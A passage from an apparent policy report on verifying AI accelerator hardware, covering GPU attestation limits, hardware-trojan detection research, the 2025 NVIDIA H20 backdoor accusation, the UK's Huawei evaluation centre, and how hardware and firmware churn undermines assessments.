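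*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) proposes using timing effects to identify individual GPUs, and checking their claimed locations partly by how long messages take to travel to computers in known places. Neither step requires a vendor's key or special hardware. A message cannot travel faster than light, so a very quick reply can rule out a distant location. According to the paper, a determined opponent can evade these location checks, and the method uses them only to reject claims that don't fit. It could expose a careless false claim about a cluster's location, but it provides no information about firmware.

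The Trusted Computing Group is more concerned with what the approved firmware contains. It concludes that if a state compelled a cloud provider to install compromised software, a hash alone would mean nothing to the customer. It recommends audits that many customers can share, and public logs of every binary that an operator installs. A log makes it harder for an operator to install a malicious version and later deny it, though it does not guarantee that anyone has inspected the binary. Such a log would support an evaluator's review of the code, provided that the attestation reports linking it to the machines are genuine.

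None of these proposals solves the problem of an operator that can forge the reports. More elaborate schemes for proving facts about an AI workload have the same problem if they rely on the same hardware. *PAL*M* (2026), for example, assumes that the GPU is trustworthy and does not defend against physical attacks, including swapping one GPU for another. The most direct remedy is for the evaluator to control or watch physical access with its own seals, cameras or staff. This would have to begin before the operator had been alone with the machines, because a seal added later would not reveal earlier tampering.

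## Inspecting chips for hidden changes

Attestation cannot reveal a hardware trojan, so an evaluator that wants to rule one out has to examine the circuit itself or at least measure its electrical behaviour. HCSEC's public reports are of little help here because the centre worked mainly on software, so most of the evidence comes from university laboratories.

*Integrity at Every Link* (Reimann, Sisejkovic and Leupers) reports that nobody has conclusively documented a trojan outside those laboratories. It mentions a Syrian radar system that failed to warn of an airstrike, purportedly because of trojans in its electronics, but notes that such cases are hard to confirm. The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence of safety, since a successful trojan would go unnoticed. But planting one takes a highly skilled and well-equipped attacker, according to an earlier survey cited in *Trojan-Free FPGA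 Hardware* (Waltoft-Olsen, Øverlier and Dyrkolbotn, 2025), a Norwegian review of how buyers might check programmable chips. Such an attacker seems more likely to be a state than a criminal gang.

### Where someone could alter a chip

An accelerator begins as design code, a text description of what the circuit should do. Software tools convert the code into a netlist, which is a list of logic gates and their connections, and then into a layout, a drawing of every shape on the silicon. NVIDIA designs its GPUs and sends the layouts to a foundry (a company that makes chips for others), usually TSMC of Taiwan. The chip is then tested, packaged and delivered.

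Waltoft-Olsen and colleagues list the threats at each stage. The table below is based on their list and adds the checks an evaluator could use.

| Stage | Who could make a change | What they could do | Checks that might find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design code | The designer's own staff | Add a hidden function | Code review, formal checks |
| Purchased design blocks | The block's vendor | Hide a circuit inside the block | The same, if the vendor supplies readable code |
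| Conversion to netlist and layout | A tool vendor or outside design house | Change gates or wiring | Equivalence checking |
| Foundry | Foundry staff, or someone who intercepts the files | Add, replace or alter cells | Imaging, electrical measurements, functional tests |
| Testing and packaging | The test or packaging company | Add parts, or rig the test equipment to hide a trojan | X-rays of the package, independent tests |
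| Transport and installation | A distributor or server maker | Swap in a counterfeit | Attestation, physical inspection |

Most research on detecting hidden changes to chips assumes an honest designer and a dishonest foundry. That assumption suits a chip company checking its supplier, but it suits a regulator or rival government less well because they may suspect the designer.

Most trojans have two parts, as Knechtel, Eslami and colleagues explain in *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*. A trigger detects a rare condition and activates a payload, which does damage such as leaking secrets, corrupting calculations or stopping the chip. *Survey of Recent Developments for Hardware Trojan Detection*, by Jain, Zhou and Guin, sorts trojans by trigger. A combinational trojan activates when certain signals occur together. A sequential trojan contains memory, so it can activate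 after a series of events or a set time. An analog trojan's trigger depends on a physical quantity, such as a slowly accumulating electric charge.

Trojans also differ in how they change the silicon. An attacker can add circuitry, replace existing circuitry, or alter the electrical properties of transistors without changing their shape. Added circuitry gives the attacker the most freedom but is also the easiest to see.

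### Checking the design before manufacture

Formal checks use mathematical proof instead of testing. Equivalence checking proves that two versions of a design, such as the code and the netlist, perform the same operations, so it can expose a change that a compromised design tool made when converting one into the other. Property checking proves that a design obeys a stated rule, for example that a secret key can never reach an output.

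Design checks happen before any chip is made, so they don't destroy any chips, but the evaluator needs the design code and a trusted version to compare with. Equivalence checking can't detect a trojan that was in the trusted version from the start. Property checking misses any trojan that breaks no stated rule. Some tools follow the circuit's behaviour for only a limited number of steps, so they can miss a trojan that activates later. No design check can find a trojan that the foundry adds afterwards.

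Reimann and colleagues consider formal verification the most promising way to prove that a design contains no trojan. They would like to extend the chain of proofs from the specification to the finished device. That would require reconstructing the netlist from each manufactured chip automatically, without errors and without destroying the chip, which nobody can do yet.

### Testing a finished chip

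Functional testing means giving a chip inputs and checking its outputs. The evaluator needs to know the correct outputs but does not need a reference chip, and the test does not destroy the chip. Manufacturers already test every chip this way for defects.

Tests can miss a trojan because it is designed to do nothing while they run. Suppose a trigger needs *k* independent signals to have particular values, and each signal is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A random test then activates it with probability 2⁻ᵏ. If *k* is 64, an evaluator who ran a billion random tests a second for a year would have about a 0.17% chance of activating it at least once.

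Engineers can improve on random tests by concentrating on rarely active parts of the circuit, but the number of possible triggers grows rapidly with the number of connections involved. A circuit with a million internal connections has about 5 × 10¹¹ pairs of connections and 4 × 10²² groups of four. Jain and colleagues add that such tests can't find sequential and analog trojans because these are too hard to activate. Even an activated trojan may leave the outputs correct, for example if it only leaks data by radio. The foundry often runs the production tests, so it can design a trojan that stays inactive during them. An outside evaluator would do better to write its own tests and keep them secret.

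### Fingerprints and sensors

Even a dormant trojan has transistors that draw a little current and can slow nearby signals. In *Trojan Detection using IC Fingerprinting* (2007), Agrawal, Baktir and colleagues proposed detecting trojans through such side channels, which are physical effects, like power consumption, that reveal what a circuit is doing. The evaluator records the power use of a few chips from a batch while they run a set of tests, then takes those chips apart to confirm that they contain no trojans. The recordings serve as a fingerprint for the batch. The evaluator can then check the remaining chips without damaging them by running the same tests and comparing the results with the fingerprint.

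Detection is difficult because the method has to separate a trojan's effect from measurement noise and from the slight manufacturing variation that makes every chip different. In simulations, Agrawal and colleagues detected trojans three to four orders of magnitude smaller than the main circuit.

This was an impressive result for the small circuits of the time, but NVIDIA's H100 has 80 billion transistors. At the same ratio, the smallest detectable trojan would have 8 million transistors, more than twice as many as Intel's original Pentium. This estimate is rough, and an evaluator can improve the ratio by activating one part of the chip at a time, as Jain and colleagues describe. But a useful trojan might need far fewer transistors than a Pentium.

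Designers can also build sensors into the chip. A common type is the ring oscillator, a small loop of logic gates whose output continuously switches back and forth. Its frequency depends on the local voltage and temperature, so extra circuitry nearby can shift it. *Mitigating Hardware Trojan Risks in the Global IC Supply Chain*, a University of Waterloo thesis, tested a network of these sensors on a 28-nanometre (nm) process. The method correctly identified whether each device contained the trojan. This is encouraging, but the test used only one benchmark trojan.

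The thesis also describes measuring a circuit's power use while feeding it random inputs. The measurements clearly revealed a trojan once it was active, but random inputs were an impractical way to activate it. The sensors had the advantage of detecting the trojan while it was dormant.

An evaluator can't add sensors to an accelerator that already exists, so the designer has to include them. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) notes that a dishonest foundry can alter the detection circuitry along with the rest of the chip. If the sensors' baseline for normal behavior comes from the chip itself, a trojan that was present from the start would be part of that baseline.

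### Forty planted changes

Imaging is the most direct method. The evaluator photographs the circuit with an electron microscope and compares it with the intended layout. This works whether or not a trojan is active, but it destroys the chip.

The best public test is *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, which Puschner, Moos and colleagues presented in 2023. They used four chips that Thorben Moos had designed during his doctorate, so they had both the chips and the design files. The chips were made with 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm processes, where a smaller number means a newer process with smaller features.

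A "red team" made ten changes per chip, and a "blue team" had to find them without knowing what or where they were. The red team could not alter finished chips, so it altered the design files instead. This left the blue team's task the same, because it still had to find places where the chip and the file disagreed. The changes involved standard cells, the small ready-made circuits from which designers build a chip's logic. For four of the changes, the chip had logic where the altered file showed only filler, and for the other six, it had a different logic cell from the one in the file.

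The blue team milled and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip to reach the cells in the lowest layer. An electron microscope then took thousands of pictures. The image of the 65 nm chip alone combines 4,225 of them, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips*. Software matched each picture to the layout, checked for logic where there should have been filler, and compared every logic cell with a reference example of the same type.

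| Process | Cells examined | Area | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Imaging time | Analysis time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 2.09 mm² | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours | 2 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 1.85 mm² | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours | 3 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 1.05 mm² | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours | 5 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 0.96 mm² | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours | 4 hours |

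The team found 37 of the 40 changes among 3.4 million cells, with 517 false alarms, few enough to check by hand. All three misses were replaced cells on the 28 nm chip. Dust and debris affected 161 cells, and on the 28 nm chip a single hair could cover a whole row.

A well-funded evaluator could afford the equipment. Imaging needs an advanced laboratory, but ordinary computers can do the analysis, as Walendy, e7p and Becker say in *Unlocking Hardware Security*, a conference talk about the study. Puschner and colleagues thought better microscopes and software would probably improve detection, and Ruhr University Bochum suggested working in a clean room.

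### Cells that look the same

Detecting hidden changes depends on the analysis method as well as the microscope. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same images with an improved method based on vias, the tiny vertical connections that appear as bright dots in the images. The method found all 40 planted changes and produced fewer false alarms than the earlier one on every chip except the 65 nm one.

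But the red team had chosen its replacement cells at random, and a real attacker would choose cells that look alike. To see how many such cells exist, the researchers averaged up to 50 images of each cell type to remove noise. They then compared types of equal width that perform different functions, and gave each pair a similarity score:

similarity = matching vias ÷ all vias in the two cells.

Two cells that have 16 vias in total, 12 of which match, score 0.75. A score of 1 means the method cannot distinguish the two cells.

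The average score was 0.5 for the 28 nm process and between 0.35 and 0.37 for the three older ones. Five pairs of 28 nm cells scored exactly 1, compared with one pair each at 90 and 40 nm and none at 65 nm. Most of the lookalikes were logical opposites, such as a cell that passes on a signal and one that reverses it. Using the layout of a small open-source processor, the researchers showed that swapping a few such cells would disable the protection that keeps ordinary programs from accessing privileged data, but they did not manufacture the altered processor.

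Dorschel and colleagues conclude that the lookalike cells are hard to tell apart because of their design, so better imaging of the same layer would not separate them. They expect the problem to be worse in more advanced processes. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from four sets of cells, and only one was as small as 28 nm. Some more expensive techniques can show differences in the chemical treatment of the silicon and might distinguish these cells, but using them across a whole chip would be slow and costly.

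Designers can leave the lookalike cells out of a design so that an attacker can't swap cells without making a visible difference. For the 28 nm processor, excluding nine cell types increased area by only 0.013% and power use by 0.022%. An evaluator can't make this change to a finished chip, but it could ask whether the designer left those cells out and record the answer in the certificate.

### Looking inside without destroying the chip

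An operator will not want an evaluator to destroy many accelerators, and taking some apart reveals nothing directly about the others. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) describes a foundry that puts a trojan in only some of the chips in a batch. In that case, finding no trojan in a few chips would not show that the rest are free of them. How many chips to sample is a question for the assessment of the whole site.

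X-rays can in principle examine every chip. *Accelerated deep self-supervised ptycho-laminography for three-dimensional nanoscale imaging of integrated circuits* (2023) imaged a 16 nm chip in three dimensions, with picture elements about 27 nm across. This required the Swiss Light Source, a particle accelerator that produces very intense X-rays, and some of the chip's layers were still ambiguous. Ordinary laboratory machines typically resolve details of 300 nm to 1 micrometre, according to *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026), which concludes that the industry has no great options for quick, non-destructive imaging below 500 nm. Laboratory machines are therefore far too coarse to image the transistors of a current AI chip, but they should be able to find an extra component in the package, where the connections are much larger.

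Evaluators can also inspect chips with lasers, because silicon is transparent to infrared light. Jain and colleagues describe a method that maps a chip's memory elements twice, once in normal operation and once in test mode. A memory element that appears only in the first map is suspicious, because an attacker would avoid connecting a trojan to the test circuitry. The method needs no reference chip, but it can find only sequential trojans, which contain memory elements. Waltoft-Olsen and colleagues note that a related laser method, which reads the state of dormant circuits, requires the evaluator to remove the chip from its circuit board and often to open its package. A chip that still works after this examination may therefore be unfit to return to a server.

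### The golden-reference problem

Most of these methods compare the suspect chip with a golden reference, a chip or design file known to be good. Who should supply that reference depends on who is under suspicion.

When an evaluator suspects the foundry, the designer's layout is a good reference to check chips against. A "known good" chip is less useful because it probably came from the same foundry. Knechtel and colleagues write that nobody can reliably assume such a chip exists if they distrust its maker. An evaluator could compare many chips with each other, but this reveals a trojan only if some of the chips lack it. If the foundry altered the masks, the stencils from which it prints every chip, all the chips will have the same trojan and the comparison will miss it.

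If the designer is the suspect, the evaluator can't use the designer's layout as a reference, because a trojan in the design would appear in both the layout and the chip. The evaluator would have to review the design itself, as HCSEC had to review Huawei's source code.

Waltoft-Olsen and colleagues concluded that an ordinary buyer could use essentially none of these methods on field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose logic the customer configures after purchase. The methods they reviewed required special laboratories, changes to the chip's design, or a trusted starting point. They thought buyers should treat the suppliers of design blocks, the chip developer and the foundry as untrusted, but found that buyers still have to rely on the vendor's word. A certification body has more money and expertise than most buyers and might get access to the design under a confidentiality agreement,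 so their conclusion is too pessimistic for an evaluator with a cooperative designer, though it seems about right for an evaluator without one.

### From benchmarks to accelerators

Researchers usually test detection methods on small public circuits with known trojans, so the success rates may not apply to accelerators.

The size of a chip design alone changes how well detectors perform. In *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs*, Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband (2025) created trojan-like patterns in netlists as large as those used in industry, and leading machine-learning detectors failed to find them. The researchers designed the patterns to challenge the detectors, so the failure doesn't show how the detectors would do against every trojan, though an attacker would also want to make trojans hard to detect.

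Imaging an H100 would also take longer. Its silicon covers 814 mm², about 850 times the area that Puschner and colleagues imaged on their 28 nm chip. At their speed, one H100 would take about 30,000 hours, or three and a half years. If false alarms occurred at the same rate per square millimetre, there would be about 300,000 of them. An evaluator could use faster industrial microscopes, run several at once, and apply the improved method of Dorschel and colleagues. But an H100's features are much smaller than those of a 28 nm chip, so it would need more pictures per square millimetre and probably have more lookalike cells. The GPU's package also contains stacks of memory chips from other makers, each with its own design to check.

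Newer processes make electrical measurements harder too. *Long-Term and Short-Term Transistor Aging in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a method that makes a trojan easier to detect by briefly stressing a chip's transistors. At 45 nm, the stress alone was typically enough. A 14 nm process runs at a lower voltage, which leaves less room to vary it. For benchmark circuits on that process, the researchers got the best results by also running the circuit faster than its intended speed. The method still worked at 14 nm, but that process is several generations older than the one NVIDIA used for the H100.

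The public test closest to current chips examined how to prevent trojans. Knechtel and colleagues ran a contest with layouts for a 7 nm process. Four teams, with 23 designers in all, tried to arrange the layouts so that nobody could fit a trojan into them, and three experts tried to insert trojans anyway. The defenders spent an estimated 3,240 hours and the attackers 1,080. Even the best layouts still had some exploitable weaknesses. No one manufactured the chips, so the contest provides little evidence about whether an evaluator could have found the trojans in finished chips. The results do suggest that some scepticism is warranted when a designer claims that a layout leaves no room for a trojan.

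Confidentiality may be a bigger obstacle than any of these. Puschner and colleagues could publish their pictures and reduced design files because a team member had designed the chips. NVIDIA's layouts are among its most valuable secrets, and the cell designs contain secrets belonging to the foundry, so NVIDIA might not be free to share everything even if it wanted to. No public study has compared a current AI accelerator with its layout, so the detection rate for such a chip is unknown.

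### The H20 dispute

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA to explain "backdoor safety risks" in its H20 accelerator. NVIDIA had designed the H20 to comply with US export restrictions, and the US government had allowed it to resume sales to China about two weeks earlier. Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) says that the regulator also asked for supporting documents.

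Tang (2025) reported in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* that the regulator cited unnamed American AI experts who said NVIDIA had mature technology to track, locate and remotely disable its chips. The regulator also pointed to calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. A bill introduced in May would have required these features, but it had not advanced. The bill is poor evidence against the H20, because lawmakers would have little need to require a feature they thought the chips already had. CPO Magazine noted that the public had seen no evidence for the accusation.

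NVIDIA denied that its chips had backdoors giving anyone remote access or control. Its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., repeated the denial in a blog post in early August, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). The post, NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, argues that a kill switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and a permanent flaw that customers could not control, unlike optional software that they run knowingly. These are sensible reasons not to build a backdoor, but the post gives no technical evidence that NVIDIA hadn't built one. It calls for "independent validation" of products but names no one who had independently examined the H20.

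China's claim was easier to prove, at least in principle, because one public demonstration of someone remotely disabling an H20 would have settled the matter, whereas NVIDIA had to prove that the alleged functions did not exist. Comparing images of the chip with NVIDIA's layout would not have helped, because a kill switch designed by NVIDIA would appear in both. The alleged functions could also have been in firmware, which a later update could change. To answer the accusation properly, NVIDIA would have had to open its designs and firmware to an evaluator that Beijing trusted. It would have had obvious commercial reasons to refuse, and the US government might also have objected.

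Chinese authorities did not wait for proof before discouraging companies from using the H20. By 12 August, they had sent notices to a range of companies, with the strongest warnings against using the chip for government and national security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025).

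## Keeping an assessment valid when products change

Even if NVIDIA had opened the H20 to an evaluator that Beijing trusted, the result would have applied only to the chips and firmware it examined. Suppliers and the operators who maintain their products both make changes after an evaluation. Britain's experience with Huawei is the best-documented case of assessments losing their value this way.

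### Five versions of one base station

The NCSC wanted Huawei to supply one version of each product to every British operator, so that HCSEC would need to evaluate it only once. It also wanted operators in other countries to use the same version, so that HCSEC could use analysis done abroad. Instead, HCSEC had to analyse five versions of the 5G base station for four operators in 2019. Huawei said the five versions belonged to a global product line, but the HCSEC Oversight Board reported that it had seen no evidence of this.

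Some of this variation had a sensible purpose. Huawei tested some builds in the configuration an operator planned to use, which made the equipment more reliable in that configuration. The HCSEC Oversight Board warned in 2019 that this could hide faults that would appear once the operator changed its settings. Similarly, the results of evaluating one operator's equipment may not hold for another operator, or for the same operator a year later.

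Huawei also tended to merge components, such as an operating system and the application running on it, which made it hard to patch one without the other. A small fix could therefore require HCSEC to re-examine a lot of code.

HCSEC aimed to evaluate each product every two years, but Huawei's patches changed so much code that an evaluation could be out of date long before the next one.

### An operating system that lost its support

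An assessment can also go out of date even if the product doesn't change. In September 2017, the NCSC, HCSEC and the operators planned a visit to Shenzhen to discuss source code and repeatable builds with Huawei. While reviewing that work, the NCSC noticed that Huawei's process for managing outside software did not cover every component, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board. One component that was not properly controlled was a real-time operating system, which is used in equipment that must respond within a fixed time. Its maker was due to end mainstream support in 2020, but many Huawei products containing it were supposed to last longer.

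Once a maker stops supporting an operating system, newly discovered flaws may go unrepaired. The one Huawei used was also risky because of its age. All its programs shared one area of memory and ran with the same privileges, so an attacker who exploited a flaw in any of them could take over the rest. Huawei bought a special support agreement to cover new flaws, but the programs would still share memory and privileges.

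Replacing the operating system was risky too. Huawei proposed moving its products to its own Linux-based system. The NCSC did not have enough evidence to judge how well Huawei would maintain it, and Huawei would have to adapt old applications to a system with different rules for memory and security. Some circuit boards might not be able to run the new software. The Board called this "an extremely difficult position for operators", who had to compare the known risks of the old system with the unknown risks of the new one. The NCSC later investigated Huawei's maintenance plans for the new system and found them unsustainable.

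Work on the boards in British networks began 18 months after the NCSC identified the problem. The HCSEC Oversight Board gave the position at the start of 2021:

| What had happened to the affected boards | Share |
|---|---|
| Updated or replaced by the end of 2019 | 17% |
| Updated or replaced during 2020 | 35% |
| Reached the end of their supported life during 2020 | 23% |
| Still in use, still in support and waiting for a fix | 25% |

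The Board called this progress "remarkable", which seems fair given that engineers often had to visit the equipment in person during a pandemic. But Huawei and the operators had fixed only 52% of the boards. Another 23% no longer counted as outstanding because their supported life had ended, and the Board did not say whether operators had removed them. Any still running would have been a greater risk than before.

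The UK government later addressed this problem in its *Designated Vendor Direction under section 105Z1 of the Communications Act 2003*, signed in October 2022. The direction bars operators from using Huawei equipment in a 5G network once support for the equipment, or for any single component in it, has ended.

### Sanctions reach the evaluator

On 16 May 2019 the United States put Huawei on its Entity List, which restricts a company's access to American technology. The first effects were modest. According to the NCSC, the restrictions mostly applied to products with more than 25% American content, and Huawei concluded that many of its components and products fell below that threshold. It had also stockpiled parts, which gave it time to redesign products around replacements. Many of the replacements came from HiSilicon, Huawei's own chip design company.

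Huawei could therefore keep supplying its British customers, but with hardware that differed from what HCSEC knew. HCSEC began to analyse the modified products in late 2019. Early indications were that it would need more effort and skill in hardware analysis to provide the same confidence as before. The Board warned that this could limit how many products HCSEC could examine, and therefore how many the operators could use.

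In December 2019, the NCSC still thought it could manage these changes. Its January 2020 advice allowed operators to keep using Huawei equipment within limits.

The sanctions also applied to the evaluator, HCSEC, because it was then part of Huawei UK, which the US had added to the list. Some of its tools and equipment arrived late or were hard to buy, but it kept to its 2019 evaluation schedule.

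On 15 May 2020 the US went much further by amending its Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule. The amended rule had no 25% threshold. A factory anywhere in the world now needed an American licence to supply Huawei with chips Huawei had designed, if it made them on equipment derived from controlled American technology. The rule also covered designs Huawei had completed years earlier. Chip makers relied so heavily on American tools that the NCSC doubted whether anyone could legally make Huawei's own processors.

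The amendment also appeared to stop Huawei from sending affected products, designs and binaries to HCSEC. The NCSC wrote that its strategy for managing the risk from Huawei was "not viable" while this lasted. Britain and Huawei had both wanted the evaluations to continue, but the US had made them unlawful, apparently as a side effect of restricting Huawei's chip supply. An international evaluator of AI hardware could have the same problem, since the US also controls exports of advanced chips and the technology for making them.

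### Why confidence "may be impossible"

Huawei had said it would not break American law, and the NCSC thought the US was unlikely to relent. In the NCSC's view, that left Huawei two ways to continue making new equipment.

Huawei could buy general-purpose processors from another company and redesign its products around them. Engineers normally choose the main chips at the start of a design, and the NCSC described fitting new ones into an old design as "fraught with risk". The NCSC saw nothing in Huawei's software record to suggest that the company would manage this safely. The US could also easily block such purchases by changing its rules again.

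The alternative was for Huawei or a partner to make chips largely without American technology. They would first have to create new design software and manufacturing equipment. The NCSC thought such a project would normally take decades, but Huawei would have to attempt it in a couple of years. The resulting equipment would be built with "unknown and untested tools" under extreme time pressure.

As with a compiler, a fault or a deliberate change in such a tool can end up in everything made with it. HCSEC would have had to examine the tools as well as the products, with about 40 staff and little prospect of hiring many more. The NCSC thought that even with enough people, HCSEC might be unable to gain confidence in tools that nobody outside Huawei had used. The NCSC concluded that establishing confidence in the redesigned equipment would be extremely challenging and "may be impossible".

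This was a forecast, because the equipment did not exist yet and HCSEC had not tested any of it. The part about capacity is plausible. HCSEC was keeping up with Huawei's existing products, but examining the new tools as well would have been a large extra task for a team of its size. The part about timing looks less certain in hindsight, because in 2023 Huawei released a phone with an advanced processor made in China, although the factory is widely thought to have used foreign equipment. But the NCSC's argument did not depend on Huawei failing, because if Huawei had succeeded quickly, HCSEC would have had unfamiliar products to evaluate sooner.

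### Removal by 2027

The government announced its decision on 14 July 2020. ITPro's *UK gov bans Huawei from 5G network in major U-turn* reported that operators would have to stop buying new Huawei 5G equipment by the end of the year and remove what they had by 2027. The culture secretary, Oliver Dowden, said this would delay Britain's 5G rollout by up to two years. BT and Vodafone had warned that they would need at least five years to remove the equipment.

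The NCSC also considered recommending that operators remove all Huawei equipment from their networks, but decided that this would be more dangerous than leaving it in place. It thought that trying to replace so much of the national network quickly would be "perilous" and would leave operators almost no capacity to improve their defences against other attackers.

It also made an exception for fibre broadband, where Nokia was the only other established supplier and excluding Huawei would have left the country dependent on one company. The NCSC therefore proposed to let operators keep buying Huawei's redesigned fibre equipment for a short period, while warning them that it might not be able to provide sufficient assurance. The operator of a training cluster would also have few alternative suppliers, so it might have to keep using a product after losing confidence in it.

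Huawei and the NCSC agreed to transfer HCSEC to a new company, Cyber Security Evaluations Limited, on 1 November 2020. The new company was not on the Entity List and existed only to hold HCSEC. The Oversight Board called the transfer the only way to keep HCSEC operating.

The 2020 policy became legally binding in October 2022, when the UK government sent a direction to 35 operators. The government's *Huawei legal notices issued* lists the main deadlines, including removing Huawei equipment from network cores by the end of 2023 and from 5G networks by the end of 2027. The direction also banned operators from installing more sanctions-affected equipment in full fibre networks, ending the exception for new fibre equipment after about two years.

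Since April 2023, the direction has also required operators to wait for an evaluation before installing any change, including an ordinary software update, to equipment they may still use. An operator may install an emergency patch first if it reasonably considers the patch critical, but it must then reduce the risk as far as it can, and the government must agree to the patch's continued use.

An emergency exception of this kind is probably unavoidable, because leaving a known flaw unpatched for weeks can be worse than installing unexamined code. But it gives a dishonest supplier a way around the evaluator, since the supplier writes the patch and can call the problem urgent.

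The test that equipment has to pass is also difficult to apply. The equipment must be at least comparable in quality and security to equivalent equipment from other vendors, but HCSEC's reports provide no evidence about those vendors' equipment.

### A changed judgement without a backdoor

Between January and July 2020, the NCSC went from allowing Huawei's new 5G equipment within limits to advising operators not to use it. The main change in that time was to how Huawei would have to make its next products. The NCSC did not report finding a backdoor in those months, and it let operators keep equipment that HCSEC had already been able to examine.

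In 2022 the government gave broader reasons, including Chinese law, Huawei's engineering and its market share. But the NCSC had already cited these in classing Huawei as high-risk in January 2020, when it still considered the risk manageable. Diplomacy may well have influenced ministers too, since the US had been pressing Britain to exclude Huawei for more than a year, though the NCSC's technical argument does not depend on that.

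### The end of public reporting

The last Oversight Board report the government published is from June 2021. City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* found that HCSEC was still working in Banbury, but that it was unclear whether anyone was still producing the reports. The government later ended the Board. TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence* quotes what seems to be the only public official explanation, a statement by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) that "stronger departmental governance arrangements" had replaced the Board. DSIT does not appear to have published the date of the change or any details of the new arrangements.

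Ending the Board did not necessarily end HCSEC's evaluations. The 2022 direction relies on HCSEC and says that no other body provided comparable protection at the time. It also provides for HCSEC becoming unable to evaluate some equipment effectively, in which case the government expected to make the operators responsible for evaluating it. This may not work well, because the UK government's *Ofcom security report for the period October 2024 to October 2025* says that some telecoms companies appeared to be struggling to test equipment before signing contracts. Ofcom, the communications regulator, did not consider the problem serious enough to investigate, and found that companies had become better at managing equipment near the end of its life.

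The public also cannot easily check whether operators are removing Huawei's equipment on time. DSIT's *Monitoring direction under s105Z12* requires Ofcom to collect information on their progress. In 2024 Ofcom withheld its report on the removal of Huawei from network cores (Ofcom, *Freedom of Information request*). When asked in 2026 for a list of breaches, Ofcom replied that DSIT would hold that information (Ofcom, *Freedom of Information request*, 2026). A few months later the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced that he would break up DSIT and divide its work among three departments (Markson, *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup*, 2026).

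Security may justify keeping details of the remaining equipment secret, but an outsider who wants to know how safe that equipment is now has to rely on public findings about products as they were in 2020.

### How often AI servers change

A training cluster changes faster than a telephone network, and some of the changes are repairs. In 2024, Meta reported that training of its Llama 3 model on 16,384 NVIDIA H100 GPUs stopped unexpectedly 419 times during a 54-day period. Meta attributed 148 of these interruptions to faulty GPUs and another 72 to the GPUs' memory. Another 47 interruptions were planned, for work such as firmware upgrades and configuration changes.

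If each of those 220 GPU and memory faults led to a replacement, Meta would have replaced about 9% of its GPUs in a year. At the same rate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would need about 25 replacements a day. After two years, the interval that HCSEC aimed for, only

(1 − 0.09)² ≈ 83%

of the original GPUs would remain. The true figure could be higher, because technicians can clear some faults without replacing anything, or lower, because operators also replace parts that fail outside a training run.

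Attestation would help an evaluator track hardware swaps, because a replacement GPU signs its reports with a different key. But the new chip might come from a different batch than the ones the evaluator sampled. A technician who swaps a whole tray in a GB200 rack replaces dozens of firmware items at once, and the spare tray may contain older firmware or parts from a different supplier.

Software updates can also make an assessment out of date. NVIDIA's published schedule for its data-centre GPU drivers has included a new production branch about twice a year, each supported for roughly a year. A driver package includes firmware that the GPU loads when it starts, so a new driver can change what an evaluator has to review and which reference values a verifier should expect. An evaluator on a two-year cycle would miss several branches, and support for the branch it had reviewed would end before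 its next review. NVIDIA also offers long-term branches with three years of support, which would suit an evaluator much better if the operator agreed to use one.

Security flaws, such as those that came to light in BMC and boot firmware in 2025 and 2026, force further updates at unpredictable times. An operator that patched those flaws promptly might have replaced firmware that an evaluator had just reviewed, while one that waited for a new review would have kept the evaluated version and its known flaw.

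If the supplier keeps good records of its source code, the evaluator can review only the parts of a product that changed and compare hashes to confirm that the rest is the same. HCSEC could rarely do this because Huawei's patches were so large and its version control was so poor. If an AI hardware supplier had repeatable builds, each new review would take much less work.

New hardware is harder to keep up with. Since 2024 NVIDIA has aimed to introduce a new generation of AI systems every year. A new generation does not change the machines already in a data centre, but the next cluster will probably contain different chips, boards and firmware. About seven years passed between HCSEC's first attempt to match Huawei's source code to a product and the first repeatable build. If an evaluator took as long with an accelerator, about seven newer generations would be out by the time it finished.

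## What existing certificates and review schemes cover

If a new generation of AI hardware appears every year, an evaluator has good reason to reuse existing work. Several schemes issue certificates or signed reports on computer products or the companies that run them. None covers a whole training cluster, and most include little about firmware.

### Certificates for products

Common Criteria is the main international scheme for certifying the security of IT products. A vendor hires a licensed laboratory, which examines one version of the product against a "security target", a document listing the protections the vendor claims. A national authority reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate, normally for five years. The vendor has to apply again to extend the certificate to a patched version.

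Common Criteria has seven levels of scrutiny, and evaluators usually start to read source code at the fourth. But the countries in the scheme's international agreement have to recognise one another's certificates only up to the second level, or whatever a shared template for that type of product requires. A certificate that most of these governments accept may therefore involve no source code review.

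FIPS 140-3 is narrower. AMD describes it as the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, the parts of a product that encrypt data and manage keys. Accredited laboratories test each module, and the US and Canadian authorities validate it, usually for five years. In an accelerator, the module may be a small part of one security processor, so the certificate provides no evidence about the rest of the firmware. A patched module can also fall outside its certificate until a laboratory rechecks it, which gives operators that must use validated modules a reason to delay patching.

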